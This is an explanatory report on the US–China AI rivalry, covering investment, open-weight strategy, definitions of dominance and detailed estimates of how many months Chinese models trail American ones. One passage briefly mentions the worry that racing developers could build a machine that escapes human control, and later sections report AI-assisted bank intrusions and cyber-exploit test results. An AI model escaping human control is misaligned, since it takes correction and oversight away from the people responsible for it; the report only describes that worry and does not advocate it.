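# The US–China competition in AI, and whether Chinese labs can become dominant without direct confrontation

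## The two countries, the companies and the question

The United States and China have the two largest artificial intelligence (AI) industries in the world. Their companies compete to build the most capable AI systems and to attract users, and both governments regard the outcome as a matter of national power. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. American companies still make the strongest models and chips. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a US House committee in April 2026 that the top Chinese models lag behind by several months or more. He added that developers from Japan to Africa, and increasingly in Silicon Valley, build products on Chinese models, which perform well and cost little or nothing. A country can therefore gain users even while its models are less capable.

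### Models, weights and computing power

The contest is mostly over large language models, programs that take in text (often images and sound too) and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Each model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, and may be unremarkable a year later.

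Developers find the weights through training. In the first stage, pre-training, computers work through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word, comparing the prediction with the actual text, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, or receives examples of good answers, and software shifts the weights towards whatever worked better. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, applies the weights to a user's request without changing them. Developers pay most of the cost of training before they release a model, while the cost of inference recurs with every request and grows with the number of users.

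Both activities take computing power, or compute, and how much a company has depends largely on the number and quality of the AI chips it can use. It can own those chips or rent capacity in someone else's data centre, possibly in a third country. Export lawyers call this renting "remote access", and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it. The same chips can usually do either job, so a developer that is short of them has to choose between training its next model and serving customers of its current one. The split within training has also shifted. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. Pre-training took 67 percent of their combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 7 percent by late 2026,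 while post-training is projected to rise from about 5 percent to 55 percent over the same period.

A developer with a finished model must also decide who gets the weights. If it publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it. The download is free, though users still have to pay for the compute. The developer earns no fee from that use and cannot take the model back. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and customers reach it through a paid service or an app. Most top American models are closed, while many top Chinese ones are open. Chan thinks that keeping models closed has brought American companies far more direct revenue, and that openness has made Chinese models popular with developers who watch their costs.

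Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether models can repair faults in real software. The best scores on it rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 in a single year, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This progress is impressive, but researchers can't use a test to compare good models once they all pass it. Claims about who is ahead depend a good deal on which benchmark the speaker picks.

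### The developers

The United States has five main AI developers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, made the Llama models, which were the standard open-weight choice for some years. Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

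The Chinese companies have more varied origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, which has overtaken Llama in popularity among open models. ByteDance, which most people outside China know only for TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and makes Seedance, a video generator that Gul ranks among the most capable of its kind.

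China has many other developers besides these five, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the phone maker Xiaomi. Gul thinks this breadth is China's real strength. If one or two Chinese companies fall behind, others remain near the frontier, and different companies may overtake the Americans in different fields without any one of them becoming a Chinese OpenAI. He has a point, but dozens of developers also have to share a supply of chips that is already short. Some of them are also small. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The Next Web reports that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, twice as many as they had in 2024.

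### What the two governments want

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by stating that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The administration expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. It proposes to achieve this dominance by removing regulation, building data centres and power supply, and persuading other countries to adopt American AI, while more strictly enforcing export controls (rules that require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad). The administration therefore wants American AI systems to be both the most powerful and the most widely used. The plan also encourages open-weight models, the field in which Chinese companies have done best.

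On Chan's reading, Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that raises output in manufacturing, medicine, research and government services, and the national "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 serves that purpose. He told the House committee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not their goal. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term generally means a system that matches or exceeds human performance across most intellectual tasks. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes much the same priorities, with more emphasis on the state's wish to monitor and steer the technology as it spreads.

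The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) disputes this. It presents frontier research and wide use as two halves of one state project, neither of which the Communist Party would give up for the other. Some of its evidence is solid. In 2020, for instance, the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute devoted to general AI. The claim that the AI Plus programme made AGI a national benchmark is weaker, because it is inferred from official targets for AI agents and similar products. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, does call for exploring "pathways towards AGI development". But according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023, and the Chinese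 phrase can equally mean "general artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous. Judging by these documents, Chan seems closer to the truth about the central government, although it has now left open the possibility of pursuing AGI.

Chan acknowledges, however, that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. Derek Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met privately with investors a month after Chan's testimony, and that a leaked transcript shows him committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, one of the specialists Thompson interviewed, believes that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers think, and calls himself an outlier for this view. Because companies train the models, some may be pursuing frontier AI even if the government prefers to put AI to use in factories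 and hospitals.

That preference does not imply indifference to the rivalry. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in state media on the dangers of AI, including threats to Party rule. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), he still treated AI as the main battleground of China's competition with the United States.

### The money

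The most quoted figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI research institute. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. American investment grew by 160 percent from the year before, and Chinese investment by 32 percent.

The ratio exaggerates the difference for two reasons. The first is that it covers only private financing, such as venture capital for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. China channels much of its money through guidance funds, which are state investment funds that seek both profit and the government's strategic ends. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of all private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025. American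 companies attracted $757.3 billion in private money from 2013 to 2025, and Stanford HAI puts federal contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 at a further $20.4 billion. Adding state and private money on each side makes the American total about two and a half times the Chinese one, rather than 23 times. This only indicates the scale of the difference, because the periods do not match and the Chinese estimate is rough.

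Stanford's private investment figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own earnings. Alibaba plans to put over $53 billion into AI in three years, or nearly $18 billion a year, which is more than Stanford's figure for the whole of China. The American advantage in this kind of spending is still very large. By Chan's figures, Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and when he testified, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. American companies have far more money for compute on any count, though how much more depends on what is included.

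### How the contest reached this point

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly ranked third in the world on one widely used index, according to The Korea Times (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*). On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule that extended the chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries (BIS, 2026).

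R1 had the most dramatic effect. It cost less than comparable American models and came from a company that hardly anyone outside the field had heard of. On 27 January 2025 DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and American technology shares lost about $1 trillion, by Gul's figure. Investors had assumed that better AI would require ever more chips and larger data centres, and a cheap Chinese model made them doubt it. The doubt soon faded, and by July Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had become the first public company worth $4 trillion, while American spending on data centres kept rising. The fall in share prices was therefore a poor guide to who was ahead. The political effect has lasted longer, and Qian thinks that many people in Washington are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock, regardless of later benchmark results.

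### Two questions

Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI. Anyone who expects Chinese companies to become dominant must therefore assume either that they can make up for their shortage of compute, with more efficient methods or domestically made chips, or that free models and wide use matter more than a few months' lead in ability. Neither requires either state to use or threaten force, blockade or sabotage against the other. Can Chinese labs become dominant without a direct confrontation between the two countries, whether in ability, in use or in power over those who depend on the technology?

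The rivalry also matters to people who do not much mind which side wins. Thompson often hears people who worry about AI safety reason that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has similarly argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian asked people around Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever feels large enough, foreign competition will always be a reason to hurry, and Chinese developers can reason the same way about the Americans. Does the competition itself, whoever is ahead, lead developers and governments to deploy AI less cautiously than they otherwise would?

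## What dominance without direct confrontation would mean

### Three kinds of dominance

A country leads in ability if its developers make the best AI systems. It leads in use if most people and companies run its systems or build products on them. It has power over dependents if others rely on it so heavily that it can dictate terms to them by threatening to cut them off. People who say one side is winning usually mean only one of these, and often give evidence for another.

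A lab can lead in ability without gaining many users. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, only to selected partners. Models that are not the best can also attract many users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that by the end of 2025 developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. No Western family of models had as many, although the top closed American models were still somewhat better.

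Use also needs defining, because different measures can put different countries ahead. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face. In the same month, American models received 93 percent of all visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models, according to figures from the think tank RAND that Luong cites. Downloads mostly reflect what developers build with, while visits reflect which chatbots the public opens.

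A supplier's power over its customers depends on how much they would lose if it withdrew. If they could carry on as before, or switch to a competitor within a week, the supplier has little power, however many customers it has. A country can also have this power without leading in AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, treats the lack of these machines as one of the main reasons Chinese chipmakers can't catch up.

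### Solar panels, 5G and operating systems

China's lead in producing and using solar power is about as strong as such a lead can be. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, China controls more than 80 percent of the supply chain for solar panels, even though many of its manufacturers are struggling financially. Fierce competition at home helped consolidate production and strengthened the country's position abroad. Similarly, in electric cars, BYD overtook Tesla during a price war that hurt BYD's profits. The United States has charged duties on Chinese solar cells since 2012, and the European Union did so for several years, but China's share of world production kept growing.

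It is less clear how much power this gives Beijing. Installed solar panels keep working without their manufacturer, so a Chinese export ban would slow the building of new solar farms but leave existing ones running. Batteries offer similar leverage over new projects, and Beijing has at least shown interest in using it. In October 2025 it announced that exporters of some advanced lithium batteries would need licences, then suspended the rule a month later during a trade truce with Washington.

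Huawei's opponents worried about its power from the start. The company won customers for its telecommunications equipment with low prices, and by the time of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, its technology was also among the best. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recalls that the House intelligence committee warned against Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE in 2012. American carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from theirs by the end of 2027. These governments acted before Huawei had shut down any network, because a supplier that maintains and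 updates a phone network might be able to spy through it or disable it.

The committee expects AI models to be harder to remove than radio equipment, since a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. The committee is probably right that such models would be hard to trace, but a downloaded model keeps working without its developer, whereas Huawei's customers need updates and spare parts from Huawei. The comparison with Huawei is therefore better evidence that Chinese models could become widespread and hard to trace than that their makers could switch them off.

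Software that anyone may copy is a closer precedent, and it has produced two different results. Linux, an operating system whose code is free to use and change, runs most of the world's servers, and no company or country can withdraw it. Luong describes how the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a government-funded version, Red Flag Linux, in the early 2000s to replace Microsoft Windows. China, like everyone else, could build on Linux without asking permission, so Linux's large lead in use gives nobody much power over its users.

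Google publishes the core code of Android, which runs on most of the world's smartphones, but licenses its app store and its own apps separately. After the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, Google stopped supplying these to new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open code, but few customers outside China wanted a phone without Google's apps, and its sales there collapsed. It responded by developing its own operating system and contributing to OpenHarmony, an open-source project meant to displace Android. Google's power over Huawei, and through it the US government's, came from the closed services that run on top of the open code.

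A technology can become a widely used base layer without giving its maker control or most of the profits. A consultant's article in the business magazine CSQ (2026) compares American AI to Apple and Chinese AI to Android, and concludes that "the country that controls the base layer wins". But nobody controls Linux, which is also a base layer, and Apple has long earned most of the smartphone industry's profits while selling a minority of the phones. The question for Chinese AI companies is whether they will keep control of something their users can't do without, such as new versions, hosting or commercial licences.

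### From price cuts to war

Price competition is the mildest form of rivalry. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes how ByteDance cut prices by 99 percent in May 2024 and how DeepSeek permanently cut its own by 75 percent. Both companies were competing with Chinese rivals at least as much as with American ones.

Trade and technology restrictions, such as American controls on chips and Chinese limits on exports of critical minerals, are more confrontational because governments impose them. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study by JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre, suggests that American dependence on such Chinese inputs has made Washington reluctant to retaliate.

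Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities, is harder to classify. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models, and calls the result stolen intelligence. Graylin replies in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, that nearly all AI companies distil their own models and one another's. Espionage, in which spies or hackers steal a model's weights or a chip design outright, is more clearly hostile, but states spy on each other in peacetime and rarely treat it as an act of war.

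Sabotage could mean damaging a data centre or secretly corrupting a training run. A blockade would most likely involve Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Open war would be a further escalation.

In this report, direct confrontation begins when one of the two states sabotages the other or openly threatens it with sabotage, blockade or force. This definition excludes export controls, because the American chip controls are already in force and counting them would settle the question of whether China can become dominant without direct confrontation. International law draws a roughly similar line. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force, and the conference that drafted it in 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures to the ban.

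Not everyone would accept that line. Graylin describes American policy as an arms race built on secrecy and denial, in which Washington is willing to treat AI development like a wartime mobilisation. A government that loses access to a vital technology may well regard this as an attack on its economy, whatever its legal status. Hacking also blurs the line, because an intruder who can copy files may also be able to destroy the system, and the victim can't easily tell which the intruder intends.

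It can also be unclear whether a state is involved at all. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, which cites public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Since anyone can download both, their origin is weak evidence of who was responsible.

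### The argument in five premises

The argument that Chinese labs could become dominant without direct confrontation rests on five premises:

1. Chinese labs stay close behind the American frontier or catch up with it.
2. They obtain enough compute to do this and to serve their users.
3. Open release and low prices win users worldwide.
4. Wide use gives lasting power over the people, companies and governments that depend on the models.
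5. American countermeasures do not stop this, and neither side resorts to force.

The conclusion is that Chinese labs gain a lead in use, which gives them power over those who come to depend on them. The first premise allows them to do this while remaining slightly behind in ability. A lead in ability would require a stronger first premise, that Chinese labs overtake the American ones and stay ahead. If only the fourth premise fails, Chinese labs could still end up with most of the world's users, but they would be widely used in the way Linux is, without the power Google has over its users.

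An argument with five premises can look more convincing than it is. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Each estimate has to take the earlier premises into account because the premises are connected. For instance, a shortage of compute makes it harder both to train good models and to serve them cheaply.

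None of the premises requires Beijing to have planned any of this. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as Beijing's deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Graylin thinks openness emerged from commercial competition, with Alibaba wanting customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanting to attract researchers, and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, wanting other companies to build on its models. Chinese models could gain the same lead in use under either account. Intentions matter more for the fourth premise, because someone has to be willing to exploit the dependence. Graylin accepts that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it sees critical national interests at stake.

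Luong gives the fullest version of the argument. She contrasts the American search for a breakthrough model with a Chinese strategy of getting AI used everywhere and improving it through use. She argues that open models and China's factories reinforce each other, and that American export controls mainly hold back the training of frontier models. But she leaves open whether China chose this approach or a lack of chips forced it to, and she acknowledges that American products still led in most types of AI application at the end of 2025.

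Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, make a much bolder argument in the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025). They claim that China is trying only to spread its technology cheaply and on a huge scale, not to build the best AI. They expect people to use Chinese platforms for everything from writing software to manufacturing, and these platforms to favour other Chinese products, such as farm drones and robotaxis. The result would be "de facto international dependence on China". Most of their examples, including ByteDance's social media, the shopping companies Temu and SHEIN, and industrial robots, come from outside the market for language models. Like Luong, they assume that neither country will use force.

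### The view that the frontier decides

The main rival view is that whoever builds the most capable AI wins, whatever everyone else is using. In its strongest form, it holds that the first country to reach AGI gains a durable and possibly permanent lead over all others, which Graylin, who rejects the idea, calls a decisive strategic advantage. People who believe this often expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that a small lead keeps growing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes this possibility as central to the American debate over technology controls. If the rival view is right, a billion people using slightly older Chinese models would do little to offset the American lead.

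This view does not make confrontation less likely. Graylin points out that a country with a temporary lead might have to launch an all-out strike to turn that lead into lasting dominance, which gives its rival a reason to act first. JPMorganChase cites two RAND researchers, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, who want the United States to prepare for an adversary that attacks to disrupt American progress towards AGI.

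Anthropic holds a more moderate version. It divides the competition into four parts: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and the ability to keep society stable while AI changes the economy. It ranks intelligence first, partly because better models attract more users, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and spreading cheap, subsidised AI abroad. Anthropic therefore accepts much of the reasoning behind the third and fourth premises and hopes to keep the first two from coming true. It proposes tightening chip controls and stopping distillation, which it thinks could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells closed frontier models and would gain commercially from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, although this doesn't make it wrong.

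Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees with parts of both views. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take decades to change economies and armies, so a short lead at the frontier is unlikely to decide the competition. But he also doubts that China would win on adoption if its models caught up, because Chinese businesses have been slow to take up earlier technologies such as cloud computing, which they use at half the American rate. This is also a problem for Luong's argument, which relies on Chinese industry adopting AI quickly.

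Much of the disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months matters. If models improve steadily, a six-month-old model will still be good enough for most customers, who may care more about price. But if AI systems start to speed up their own development, a country's six-month lead could grow to a year before its rival reaches the level the leader started from.

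## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones in general ability. The estimates vary because researchers use different tests and count the months in different ways. Chinese labs have stayed close behind the frontier so far, but there is little evidence that they have caught up, except on a few kinds of task.

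### From test scores to months

Measuring the lag in months requires a score for each model's general ability and each model's release date. The research institute Epoch AI publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. A simple average of those results would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them.

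Epoch's solution comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each model has a single ability, while each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability:

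expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A program then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Epoch AI calculates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones on each date. It takes the highest-scoring Chinese model available that day and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. The lag is the time between the two dates. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

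Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 157.3 points in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. The leading American model in February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, has 156.2. American models first passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which has 158.6. Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 months behind on the day of its release.

A day earlier, the lag would have been 7.1 months. The best Chinese model on 15 July was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points, a level that American models had passed on 11 December 2025. The lag fell to 4.4 months the next day, then grew by a day every day to almost six months by 1 September, because no Chinese developer had released anything better. People who measure the gap just after a big Chinese release, when most of the articles appear, will find it small.

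Averaging over many days avoids this problem. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag in Epoch AI's series averaged seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. American companies made every model that held the top score during those three years. Applying the same rule to Epoch's September 2026 scores gives an average lag of about six months for January to August 2026, so the lag has shrunk a little, if at all.

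### The main estimates

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. The result is a fair guide to the gap between the countries, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. The two gaps differ somewhat because Meta's Llama models counted as open in the earlier years and Alibaba keeps some models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag of open models at three months. Its figure for January to May 2026 was four months.

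In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each of the five fields equal weight. It scored the models with a simpler form of item response theory, without slopes, on a scale where every additional 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

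CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Epoch uses partly different tests, and its September 2026 scores support this finding, with 149.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in cyber ability, meaning skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In mid-2026 it found that two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on one set of 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 came closest to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. AISI got much the same result with a second kind of test, according to the technology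 news site The Decoder.

Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a more recent cyber estimate. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on a version of the ECI that covers only cyber tests. A Tom's Hardware article presented this as the gap between open and closed models in general. The "nine months" in the same article is a projection, not a measured gap.

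Other estimates use an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks up when a closed model first reached the same index score as each new open model. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026.

| Date | Source | Models | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American model on each day since 2023 | ECI; scores within one point count as equal | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
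| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open and best closed model since 2023 | ECI | 3 on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and best closed model, January to May 2026 | ECI; open model counts as level unless clearly worse | 4 on average (6 by a stricter rule) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields, some of them not public | About 8 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 3.4 |
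| Mid-2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tests only | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI, from early results | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests only | 6 to 7 |

How far GLM-5.2 was behind American models depends heavily on the test. It was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, 4.3 months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and 6.9 months behind on the ECI by the rule Epoch uses for the two countries. According to scaling01, 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index comes from short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job by operating other software. He thinks the index measures everyday usefulness well but general ability poorly.

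Even the largest of these averages is well short of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could give the United States.

### How a gap of eight points became four months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open model was on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed one, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, and that it was four months behind. These two figures appear inconsistent. Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that speed 8 points take almost seven months.

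Most of the difference comes from how Epoch handles uncertainty. An ECI score is an estimate that would change slightly if the models were tested on a slightly different set of benchmarks. Epoch therefore recalculates all the scores many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results (bootstrapping). If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up, so an open model can count as level with a closed model that is probably better.

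In the May data, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.5. The margins of error are wide enough that the two may well be equal. American models passed Kimi K2.6's score on 18 November 2025, the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and passed Gemini 3 Pro's score on 11 December. Treating the two as equal therefore shortens Kimi K2.6's lag by at least three weeks.

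When Epoch requires the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. The remaining month is probably due to rounding. The frontier moves in jumps, and Epoch counts back only to the last day before a better closed model came out, which always shortens the measured lag. Four months is best read as the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six months as the better single estimate.

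The same leniency helps explain why Epoch found that open models lagged by an average of only three months since 2023, while Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over nearly the same period. Epoch used the fixed margin of one point when it compared countries.

### Stanford's 2.7 percent

One widely quoted figure makes the gap look far smaller. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings, and the American model's rating of 1,503 was 2.7 percent higher than the Chinese model's 1,464.

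This division is meaningless because Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change Arena's predictions about which model would win, but it would shrink the American lead to 1.6 percent, while subtracting 1,000 points would increase it to 8.4 percent.

Only the difference of 39 points counts. Arena's ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The chance that the higher-rated model wins a comparison is

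1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would therefore prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, excluding ties. The lead is narrow, so Stanford was right that the two models were close on Arena, though its percentage is the wrong way to express the gap.

Models can score close together on Arena and still differ widely in ability, because many of the questions people type into a chatbot are easy for any good model, and the vote then depends on style or length. On CAISI's scale, which has almost the same unit as Arena's (200 points multiply the odds by about three on both), DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5. The two comparisons use different pairs of models, but they also measure different things, since Arena's scores are based on which answers people prefer and CAISI's on how often a model completes hard tasks.

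### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best evidence for the view that China has caught up. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and is larger than any earlier open model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Anthropic and OpenAI had released these models only one to seven weeks earlier.

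Kimi K3 also did well in independent rankings. Artificial Analysis placed it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 reports that it ranked first in WebDev Arena, ahead of Fable 5, in a comparison of how appealing models' web pages are. It matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill is valuable to an AI developer because faster code makes every experiment cheaper.

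Ryan Fedasiuk, an American specialist on China, has claimed that China has caught up. According to a Stanford HAI brief on four families of Chinese open models, such models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" in ability and adoption.

But Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks itself. scaling01 points out that 24 of them test vision or agent tasks, and that none covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, very long documents or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, when Epoch tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The results do support the narrower claim that Kimi K3 was comparable to frontier American models in coding, which scaling01 accepts.

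The ECI combines these strengths and weaknesses into one score. From the first results, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5. Epoch's figure in September was almost two points higher, but both scores fall between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. His estimated lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months still stands because he measured it from the release dates of those two models. He also fitted a trend line to each country's best models, which gave a lag of 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same two methods gave lags of about one and a half months and about three months, respectively.

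A model ranked third can be far behind the first, and Kimi K3 has since fallen from third to ninth. The fall shows how briefly a high rank lasts in this field, but not that Kimi K3 was worse than people thought in July, because a model also loses places whenever competitors release better ones.

Early users were less impressed by Kimi K3 than the rankings would suggest. A week after the release, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* summed up the technical verdict as "meh". The model looked efficient on paper but used far more tokens than its American competitors. Users pay for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive. Semafor thinks Chinese open models typically attract attention with their benchmark results and then disappoint.

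The clearest evidence that Chinese models are behind comes from hacking. On 23 July CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. According to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models, which the assessment didn't name, averaged 76.2 percent. The tests included ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder reports that the leading American models produced complete exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none.

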